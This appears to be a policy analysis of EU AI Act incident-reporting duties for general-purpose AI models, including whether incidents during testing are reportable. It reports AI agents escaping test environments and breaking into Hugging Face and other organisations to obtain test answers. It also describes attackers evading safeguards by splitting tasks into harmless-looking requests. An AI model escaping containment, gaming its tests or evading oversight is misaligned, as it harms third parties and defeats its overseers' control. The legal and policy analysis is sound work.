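The drafters had some reason to leave out near misses. "Could have happened" is a loose test, and a company that blocks thousands of dangerous requests a day could not report each one. But failures without harm are usually more common than failures with harm, and they can show that a safeguard is weakening before anyone is hurt. A regular count of near misses by type would have taken little work and given officials much of that warning.

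### The theft of patient records: an invented case

In late January 2027, criminals use a signatory's model to break into a chain of clinics and copy patient records. The clinics discover the theft within days, but nobody connects it with the model. On Monday, 1 February, a security firm working for the clinics sends the signatory a log showing that its model wrote the program the attackers used.

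The signatory has five days from 1 February to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report is due by Saturday, 6 February. The theft probably also infringes obligations that protect the patients' fundamental rights. The deadline for reporting that would be 16 February, but the shorter period applies. In the report, the signatory gives the approximate dates, describes the harm and the log, states that it has closed the attackers' accounts, and recommends that the authorities warn other clinics. It also states that it does not yet know how the attackers got past its safeguards.

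The first update is due by 6 March. By then the signatory has found that the attackers split the job into small requests that each looked harmless. In the second update, due by 3 April, it reports that it is testing a filter that examines a user's requests together. It puts the filter into service on 10 April and, having given the clinics what help it can, considers the incident resolved. It no longer needs to send a third update, which would have been due by 1 May.

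The final report is due by 9 June, 60 days after 10 April. It must contain the root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as a dozen earlier attempts with the same method that the old safeguards happened to stop. The Office may therefore first learn about those attempts more than four months after the company connected its model with the theft. If the attackers had also failed at the clinics, and the company had changed neither its Framework nor its Model Report, the Office might never have learned about any of the attempts.

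The signatory must keep its notes of 1 February 2027 until at least 1 February 2032, and its copy of a final report dated 9 June 2027 until at least 9 June 2032. These reports do not replace any duties the clinics or the signatory may have to other authorities, for example under data protection law.

### The Commission's template

The Commission published a template for incident reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the template as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow Commitment 9. A company that has not signed the Code can therefore use the template to see what information the Office expects. The Commission said the template would make reporting consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template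 for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

The law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the reporting form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, even though companies report in stages. This matters little while reports are few. If they become common, officials could count an update as a new incident or fail to notice that a final report never arrived.

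Both the Code and the Commission state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which companies must report data breaches and reporting one does not automatically lead to a penalty. But it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

The principle prevents the Commission from treating the filing of a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not stop the Commission from using the report's contents. The root cause analysis must name any safeguards that failed, so a company that had neglected those safeguards would be supplying evidence against itself. Companies will probably still report incidents that are likely to become public, because concealment would look worse later. They have less incentive to report incidents that only they know about.

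### The separate duty for high-risk AI systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a second reporting duty, for providers of high-risk AI systems such as programs that sort job applications. It uses the same definition of a serious incident. Its deadlines are also at most 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases, but it has no special deadline for cyber breaches. A provider may submit an incomplete initial report.

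Most of the differences make Article 73 stricter. Providers report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, and that authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. Neither Article 55 nor the Code gives the AI Office a deadline to act. The reporting period under Article 73 can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, whereas under the Code only the signatory's own awareness counts. Article 73 also forbids the provider, until it has informed the authorities, to alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Commitment 9 has no equivalent, so a signatory could retrain a faulty model before officials could examine it.

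One event can trigger both duties. If a recruitment program built on a large model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the program's provider would report to the national authority and the model's provider to the AI Office. The national authority must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so the Commission could compare two independent accounts of the same failure. This comparison will not be possible until Article 73 applies, which has been postponed to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

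Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft in August 2026 on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, and no final version appears to be public.

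The draft explains what counts as a serious incident, how to judge whether an AI system caused it, and when a provider becomes aware of it. Providers of large models face the same questions, but the European Commission (2025) states in the draft's fourth paragraph that it does not cover their duty under Article 55(1)(c). They may borrow its reasoning because the definition is the same, but they cannot be sure that the AI Office will accept it. The duty that already applies therefore has less official explanation than the one that starts in December 2027.

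## Three views of what the duties are for

The Code of Practice is meant to assess and reduce systemic risks. That aim does not settle whether the AI Office should also use the reports as evidence for stricter rules, and people who follow the Act closely disagree about this. Some want officials to collect facts now so that lawmakers can base later rules on them. Others distrust any call to wait for evidence because companies hold most of it, and they support the duties as a way to make companies disclose it. Critics, including Meta and staff at Hugging Face, think the duties already require too much or focus companies on the wrong risks.

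### Record now and regulate on the record

The companies that train the most capable models test them before anyone else can, and they know about failures that never reach the press. Governments mostly know what companies choose to tell them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and the others who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the "unique information" the AI Office receives to narrow this gap. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. They also recommended regular reviews, which would let later versions draw on what officials had learned.

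Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that companies should be required to report. Companies may be reluctant to disclose accidents, and when disclosure is voluntary, a company that describes an accident openly attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A legal duty removes this incentive to stay silent. They were writing mainly about American state laws, which they consider far too narrow, but they expect the AI Office to receive information that would also be useful to the United States.

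Their most ambitious claim is that observing real incidents can help resolve both political and empirical disagreements. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how this might work. Models that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. This could be seen as an early case of people losing control of a model, or as software using every available means to finish its task. Several facts would narrow the gap between these readings, such as how hard the environment was to escape, whether the instructions pushed the models to succeed at any cost, and how long OpenAI took to notice. Most people on either side would probably agree that a model escaping a well-built environment without encouragement is more worrying than one escaping through an obvious gap in a poorly secured one.

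Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors made a related case in *Science* in July 2025, arguing that AI policy should itself produce evidence. Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, they wrote, while those who wait may leave people exposed. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect independent researchers, who now risk bans or legal action if they probe a model's safeguards. The group most values evidence about marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. It also wants policymakers to help scientists reach consensus, but expects this to be difficult given the "striking divides" among AI researchers, as the co-authors put it in *Top Scholars Call for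 Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

The Act suits this plan fairly well, because lawmakers deliberately left the detailed duties to the Code, which is easier to change than a law. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) presents the rules on general-purpose models as an example of law adapting to new information. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not address such models. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and others pointed this out in a consultation that August, and negotiators had added rules for them by December 2023.

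This case is weak where it assumes that facts will lead to agreement. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations, President Trump accused Congress of wanting to regulate the AI industry "out of business", while five Democratic senators urged him to help make safety testing permanent for the most advanced models (Mint, *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry 'out of business'*). Both sides knew about the same events but drew opposite conclusions. Uuk's history raises a similar problem. The warning was on file from August 2021 and some governments had begun to work on it, but by Uuk's own account it took ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 to make the gap politically impossible to ignore.

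Arnold and Llerena could reply that neither side in Washington had seen much, because OpenAI had published only a summary and the lessons depended on details it left out. That is a fair answer, but it means the people who disagree must see the details. The Act requires the Commission to keep incident reports confidential, so the reports can settle arguments only among the people allowed to read them. Bommasani and his co-authors saw this difficulty in the Act. They accepted that there are good reasons to share some information only with governments, but noted that journalists, academics and citizens often find harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest a partial remedy under Article 78, which lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. They also want governments to publish what they safely can.

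### Waiting for evidence favours delay

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, partly on the ground that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise this kind of reasoning. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that demanding it first may delay the rules that would produce it.

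They also distrust the evidence that already exists. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them. Researchers tend to study what they can measure, and openly hostile statements about a group are much easier to find in a model's answers than subtle bias in the words it associates with that group. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up on its tenth launch, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. Companies also do much of the research themselves. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

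Industries have used scientific uncertainty to delay action before. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer, a prominent sceptic of climate action, argued that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues see the same tactic in the disputes over acid rain and the ozone layer, where industry promoted biased research and then cited the resulting doubt as a reason to wait. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run such a campaign, but later split with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

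Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because governments need such rules to understand the risk. The main drawback is that some companies will do paperwork the regulator did not need.

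Process rules can also change how companies behave. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later use the document in court. If every company must record the dangers it finds and expects outsiders to read the record, managers have a reason to deal with the dangers first. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", short for the "duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds".

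They list 15 rules of this kind, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In February 2025, when the Code was still in draft, they judged that the EU had adopted nine of them in full and five in part. That put it well ahead of the six countries they compared it with (Brazil, Canada, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States). The only rule missing entirely from EU law was a power for courts to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

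Casper and colleagues want much the same duties as those who want to build a record first. One objection to their list is that disclosure puts developers on a slippery slope to stricter regulation. They answer that if stricter rules follow, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive. The Code's chairs hope for the same result. Arnold and Llerena took several of their questions about the Hugging Face break-in from Casper.

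The Bommasani group has also moved closer. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 others asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues criticised its proposed milestones as too vague to use and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed their industry affiliations. All 17 then signed the 2025 article in *Science*, in which they cite the tobacco and fossil fuel cases as failures to avoid and urge policymakers not to remain idle.

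The two groups still disagree about how to treat an absence of recorded harm. Casper and colleagues find little reassurance in it, because a disaster may have no precedent. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI took the same position in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. SaferAI was one of the organisations that urged the Commission in July 2026 to use its new powers actively. Touzet wanted officials to act without waiting for a major incident, and not to ignore biological risks or loss of control merely because no "warning shot" had occurred.

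The danger proved real in all of the historical cases, so they cannot show how often people who asked for more evidence were right. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so by 1965 the industry was denying existing evidence. In early 2025 there was much less evidence on loss of control.

The distinction between process and substance also covers only part of Article 55. Documenting tests and reporting incidents are process duties, but the article also obliges providers to mitigate risks. A signatory of the Code that finds a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the model again. That can affect what the company can sell, so ignorance alone does not justify the duty to mitigate. The 7D effect depends on people outside the company reading the documents. Casper and colleagues gave the EU only a partial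 mark for making documents available and none for comparison in court, so the AI Office must provide most of the scrutiny.

### The duties ask too much or look for the wrong things

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He said this over-reach would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that want to build on them. Some European companies, including Mistral AI, had recently asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, but the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

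Kaplan did not name the measures he meant, but the Framework, the Model Report and the reporting of stolen model weights fit his description, since Article 55 mentions none of them. Signatories also promise to meet open-ended standards, such as keeping their Framework "state-of-the-art", and officials may later interpret these more strictly than the company did. A company that hasn't signed the Code can base its arguments on the Act's short text alone.

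Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is less convincing, because the four duties apply whether or not a company signs. Outside the Code, Meta has to work out for itself what will satisfy the Commission, and Kroet reported that non-signatories could expect more inspections. Meta could also have signed only part of the Code, as xAI did. Meta does not reject EU codes in general. In July 2026 it agreed to sign a separate one on labelling AI-generated content, although Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned of "additional regulatory complexity for providers". Meta had been labelling such content since 2024, so that code probably required little new from it.

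American critics emphasise that the burden falls mainly on American companies. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) counts 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the systemic-risk threshold, of which 7 are American and only one is European. Fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover, including revenue unrelated to AI. Microsoft, for example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was on course for $13 billion a year, less than 5 per cent of the total. Chinese developers risk much less because their chatbots have only 0.03 per cent of the European market. Nagrath fears that large fines would leave American companies with less to invest while China catches up.

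Nagrath quotes a maximum fine of 7 per cent, but the ceiling for breaching the duties on models is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3 per cent would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of that annual AI revenue, so the point about diversified companies still holds. But that argument concerns penalties for breaking the rules and does not show that writing reports is expensive. American companies are the most affected because they build most of the models concerned. Casper and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments.

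The US government has been hostile to EU digital regulation more generally. According to Soares, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. European businesses are less united in their views. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the break-in at Hugging Face.

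Staff at Hugging Face itself had raised a different objection, and it is a more serious one for anyone who hopes the duties will produce evidence. Their company hosts models that anyone can download, so it has a direct interest in rules that small developers can follow. In Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the Code's third draft, they welcomed several changes, including clearer criteria for release decisions and the use of past incidents as evidence. They objected to the list of risks that developers would always have to assess. They considered cyberattacks a concrete risk that developers could measure and reduce, but thought that the other three lacked a scientific basis:

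- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they cited a study which found that existing models posed no immediate biological risk and that researchers still needed better ways to study future ones.
- On harmful manipulation, they saw no convincing evidence that better models play a major part in problems such as online misinformation. The draft also left developers to define both "harmful" and "manipulation", although their commercial interests might conflict with public health.
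- Loss of control seemed to them "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

They argued that without an agreed scientific method, nobody can prove they have assessed these risks properly. Large companies could still submit results "somewhat thematically related" to each heading, while small and open developers, who depend on shared research, could not. If they are right, the AI Office would receive documents that look like evidence but measure little, and the rules would favour companies that disclose less about their methods. They also disputed the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, because small teams were increasingly matching the best models by building on open ones.

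The staff also complained that the draft would give outsiders less information. An earlier draft had encouraged larger developers to share their evaluations and related research data, but the third draft discouraged it. Information on energy use, on the handling of personal or prohibited data and on certain tests would go only to the authorities, although companies that build on a model need some of it to judge where they can safely use it. The staff wanted the Code to put more weight on transparency and copyright, where the effects are immediate and reach most models.

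### How disagreement among scientists shaped the four specified risks

The final Code kept all four risks from the draft, and every signatory has to assess them. For other risks, a company first has to decide whether its model poses them. This division is due in large part to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which led the drafters towards subjects that scientists disagree about.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* is a review of the evidence by 96 experts led by Bengio. According to a summary by Bommasani and his co-authors, the harms that already occur include scams, sexual images made without consent, biased or unreliable answers, and breaches of privacy. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control is only partial, and experts make very different predictions about these risks.

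The evidence is strongest for scams and bias, but the Act's definition of systemic risk excludes harms that a much older model can cause, such as fraudulent emails. The definition therefore favours risks that may be only starting to appear. To address the missing data, signatories to the Code recognise in a recital the importance of the precautionary principle where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment. They also accept that they should consider how fast models are spreading and improving. On this point, the Code is closer to Casper and colleagues than to those who would wait for incidents.

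As a compromise, Hugging Face's staff had proposed moving the three disputed risks to a list of "other types", at least until a review two years later, while larger companies could continue their research on them. But each company could then have decided for itself whether to examine those risks, and the AI Office would probably have had little comparable evidence by the review. Keeping them on the main list was the better choice, because mandatory tests are one of the few ways to find out whether a disputed risk is real. Bommasani and his co-authors likewise treat disagreement among experts as a reason to collect evidence faster. The drawback is that companies must test for risks before scientists agree on how to do so.

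The two groups of critics also blame industry for opposite errors. Casper and colleagues suspect companies of playing down risks to avoid regulation. Hugging Face's staff wrote that the research used to justify the draft's list came mainly from commercial developers whose success depends on how powerful their models seem, and who describe them in overly human terms. Both criticisms can be true of the same company, which may profit from a model's fearsome reputation but lose money if it has to restrict the model. In either case, officials need results that someone outside the company can check.

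Sixteen months after the staff compared loss of control to science fiction, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The models had not been instructed to do this, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. This was not the worst case, since OpenAI apparently regained control once it noticed, but the risk is now hard to call implausible. The study the staff cited on biological risks covered the models of its time, so it cannot settle the question for those of late 2026.

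Lena-Maria Böswald of the research organisation Interface told Soares that AI has significant persuasive power even over people who know they are talking to a chatbot. Persuading someone in a conversation falls far short of harming a whole society, however, and companies still set their own risk tiers for manipulation. The complaint about transparency also remains valid. A recital in the final Code recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but does not require it, and signatories publish summaries of their risk documents only where "necessary".

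The list may not be settled either, since the Commission's own examples of systemic risk also include damage to fundamental rights.

### Four questions that divide the three views

Much of this dispute is about whether the duties cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Arnold and Llerena want governments to see more of what happens inside companies, because the most capable models are often in use there before the public can reach them. Critics who already see over-reach would see more of it in a reading of the Act that covers testing. If the duties do not cover testing, some of the incidents most likely to change people's minds will be missing from the record.

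The Code's chairs expect the documents to contain real information about how companies manage risk, while Hugging Face's staff expected test results only loosely connected to the dangers. The best way to judge between these views is to compare what companies have written.

The AI Office's ability to check what it receives matters to all sides. The chairs asked for many more staff, and the 7D effect depends on companies believing that someone will read their documents critically. If officials cannot tell careful work from careless work, honest companies bear the cost of complying while others can submit almost anything.

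It is also uncertain how a worrying record would lead to a new rule. The chairs rely on regular reviews of the Code, while Casper and colleagues rely on good information to persuade policymakers. Meta and Nagrath already consider the duties excessive, so they have reason to want a high bar before the Commission adds more. But if nobody has to act on the record by a set date, collecting evidence could become another way to delay.

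## Whether the duties cover incidents during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the companies to report this. If it did, the AI Office can expect reports of similar incidents and can act against a company that hides one. Otherwise, the Office depends on companies to volunteer information about testing, the stage at which they run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

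### What the companies knew and when they told the Commission

Two OpenAI models escaped and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some of the filters that normally block such work. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, which programs use to access one another. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

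Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to the report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents (models set up to carry out long tasks unaided) were probably responsible. It announced this the next day.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration, whereas OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment. Anadolu Agency traced the faulty tests back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

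| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 11–13 July | During tests dating back to April |
| Company connects its models with them | 20 July | Before 30 July |
| Company informs the Commission | By 21 July, according to officials | By 30 July, according to officials |
| Company goes public | 21 July | 30 July |

The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI had until 25 July, counting from 20 July. If the only reportable harm had been to property or fundamental rights, the limit would have been 15 days, or 4 August. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express. If so, OpenAI reported at least four days before the 25 July deadline.

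It is harder to say when OpenAI became aware. The company says it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company also wrote in its technical report that in late May it saw models escaping from their test environment and let the evaluation run. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened, so these escapes could not have started the Code's reporting period for that break-in. An escape that harmed nobody was at most a near miss, which needs no separate report.

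The May escapes matter more for judging what OpenAI should have suspected in July. OpenAI had recently seen its models escape, so when it read on 16 July about an attack by an unidentified autonomous agent, it had some reason to check its own logs that day. If suspicion was reasonable from 16 July, the deadline was 21 July, the day OpenAI went public, and OpenAI would still have just met it. It would have been late only if someone at the company knew during the attack, which OpenAI denies.

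Anthropic's position is less clear, because the five-day limit runs from when it first connected its models with the break-ins. A report to officials on 29 July, the day before it went public, would have met the limit only if Anthropic had made that connection on 24 July or later.

A company can also tell officials about an incident without filing a report that covers the Code's seven initial items. The officials said the companies had been in contact with the Commission and that both would report more information. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. So the officials may well have heard before the public did, but learned little more than the public was about to learn. That would formally meet the deadline but give the Office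 hardly any of the advantage that early reporting should bring.

The Commission could not have fined a company for any of this in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. But a company that still owed a report then would have been in breach from the first day of enforcement.

### The exemption for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (Recital 25).

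Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the legislators never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an escape counts as the company putting the agent into service.

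A legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that a model used only for research or development before release is not a general-purpose model under the Act. It concludes that a company still testing a model is not yet a provider, so nobody has to report an incident during testing. The commentary calls this a structural gap in the Act and says it arose because legislators had finished models in mind.

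A court would have to stretch the exception for testing in real-world conditions to cover either OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A hospital that tries out a diagnostic program on its patients before buying it would fit that description. Although Hugging Face is a real company, OpenAI planned a closed exercise and did not mean to test anything on it. Anthropic's tests come a little closer, because its models did work on the open internet, but only by mistake. The definition also refers to systems, not models.

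### The case for a duty to report

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch concluded in October that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, and several arguments favour that conclusion.

Some reasons to think the duties apply before release come from the duties themselves. Article 55 and Recital 115 mention a model's development as well as its use, and the two-week notice under Article 52 often falls due long before release. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, companies could ignore that notice until the model went on sale.

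The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything from the large pre-training run onwards as part of a single model lifecycle. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, signatories to the Code must also judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before continuing to develop it.

These arguments show that the drafters were concerned with risks that arise before release. They are weaker evidence that an accident during testing must be reported, because the article places its duties on providers, and a provider is someone who has placed a model on the market. Neither a recital nor the Commission's guidelines can override Article 2(8). On this reading, a company that later releases its model must have assessed the risks of developing it, but it has none of these duties if it never releases the model.

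The Commission makes a narrower argument. An unnamed official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this with a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly warned in comments to MLex (2026) against a reading that creates a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

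This is sensible policy, since there is little reason for an exemption meant to protect research to cover its accidental effects on outsiders, but it is harder to find in the Act's text. Under the Act, a company makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The argument would also produce odd results. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and that OpenAI took a month to tell the government. A test agent that did the same in Australia would presumably have no effect on the EU market, so the AI Office could not require a report, although the same weakness might next cause damage in Europe. It is also doubtful whether Anthropic's models "escaped" at all, because their test environment was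 open to the internet from the start.

The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. The likely basis is Recital 97, which states that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected. A model that writes much of the code in a company's products might therefore be on the market even if no customer uses it directly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

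Testing fits this argument less well than everyday internal use. A test of a model's hacking skills does not provide a service to anyone, although a company may need the result before it can sell the model. The condition about people's rights fits better, because an agent that copies a third party's customer records affects the people in them. But if ordinary testing counted as market placement, Article 2(8) would exempt almost nothing. The Commission would have to explain which tests count, and it has not done so.

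### The model OpenAI had already released

All these arguments are ways around the exemption for unreleased models, which may not cover one of the two models involved. Arnold and Llerena identify the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed GPT-5.6 would become available the next day. The attack began on 11 July, two days after the planned release.

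If that release covered Sol and included the EU, OpenAI had placed Sol on the market two days before the break-in. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before a model reaches the market, so testing Sol on 11 July was not exempt. OpenAI was also already Sol's provider, and the duties applied in full because the delay until August 2027 covers only older models.

OpenAI could answer that the version it tested was not the one it sold, because it had reduced Sol's tendency to refuse dangerous requests and removed the filters customers encounter. Arnold and Llerena themselves attribute the break-in to "systems not yet available to the public", and Euronews reported that both incidents happened before the models were released in the EU. But the duty applies to the provider of a model, and the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's changes to a model after release as part of the same model's life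 cycle. If altered versions did not count, a company could avoid most reports about a released model by switching off a filter before each test. The guidelines are not binding, though, and a court might see a version with fewer safeguards as a research tool.

The argument also depends on what Sol did. OpenAI has described the attackers as agents built on a combination of the two models. Under the Code an indirect link to the harm is enough, so Sol need not have carried out most of the attack. But the argument would fail if the unreleased model broke into Hugging Face alone while Sol's agents stayed behind. The investigators' reports of August 2026 are a better guide to Sol's role than OpenAI's July summary.

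The best ground for holding that OpenAI owed a report is that its test included a released model, because this argument relies on the ordinary meaning of the exemption and needs no theory about escape. Had the test involved only the unreleased model, the Commission would have had to rely on its weaker arguments. That will often be the case, since companies increasingly use their best models in-house before selling them, so later incidents might not be reportable, as Bastians and Herbosch warn. For Anthropic, the answer would depend on which of its three models had been released at the time of each break-in.

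### The case that OpenAI reported without having to

Even if the Act covers the test, the event must still meet its definition of a serious incident, and Fischer and Presta doubt that it does. The break-in caused no death or injury and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and it arguably did not infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. They note that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, but that the guidelines are not binding.

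HSF Kramer was more cautious in July because the answer depended on facts that investigators were still establishing. Hugging Face had not yet finished checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. If the stolen files included personal data, the break-in could have infringed privacy duties, and the Act does not require that harm to be serious. If the agents took only technical files and keys, the case would rest on damage to property. Hugging Face had to replace its credentials and pay for outside investigators, but most people probably wouldn't call that serious harm to property.

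A cautious company would report a testing incident even if the duty to do so were unclear. OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet once Hugging Face had published, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. By telling the AI Office early, OpenAI gained credit for openness without having to accept that the law required the report, and the Office received the information without having to prove it was entitled to it.

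OpenAI's incident report, which the Commission confirmed in September, shows the same pattern. It concerned a German wiki that press accounts describe as largely abandoned and filled since the spring with messages from OpenAI's agents. Hennis (2026), a consultant, points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event hardly meets the Act's definition, since nobody died and no published account suggests a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission did not say under which article OpenAI had filed the report. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the definition would have been awkward for a company that had just promised to disclose more.

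The AI Office therefore received a report on an event that may have fallen well below the threshold, which is encouraging. But a company that reports voluntarily also chooses when to report and how much to disclose. Google's Gemini models broke into three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta cite this case, among others, to argue that companies currently decide for themselves what to report. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's Scientific Panel also warned in October that many incidents may go unreported.

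### How American state laws handle the same incident

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins, but three states have passed reporting laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply to "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena found that they define the term identically.

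The definition has four branches. Three require actual harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws set at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth branch covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no injury results. It excludes deception in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

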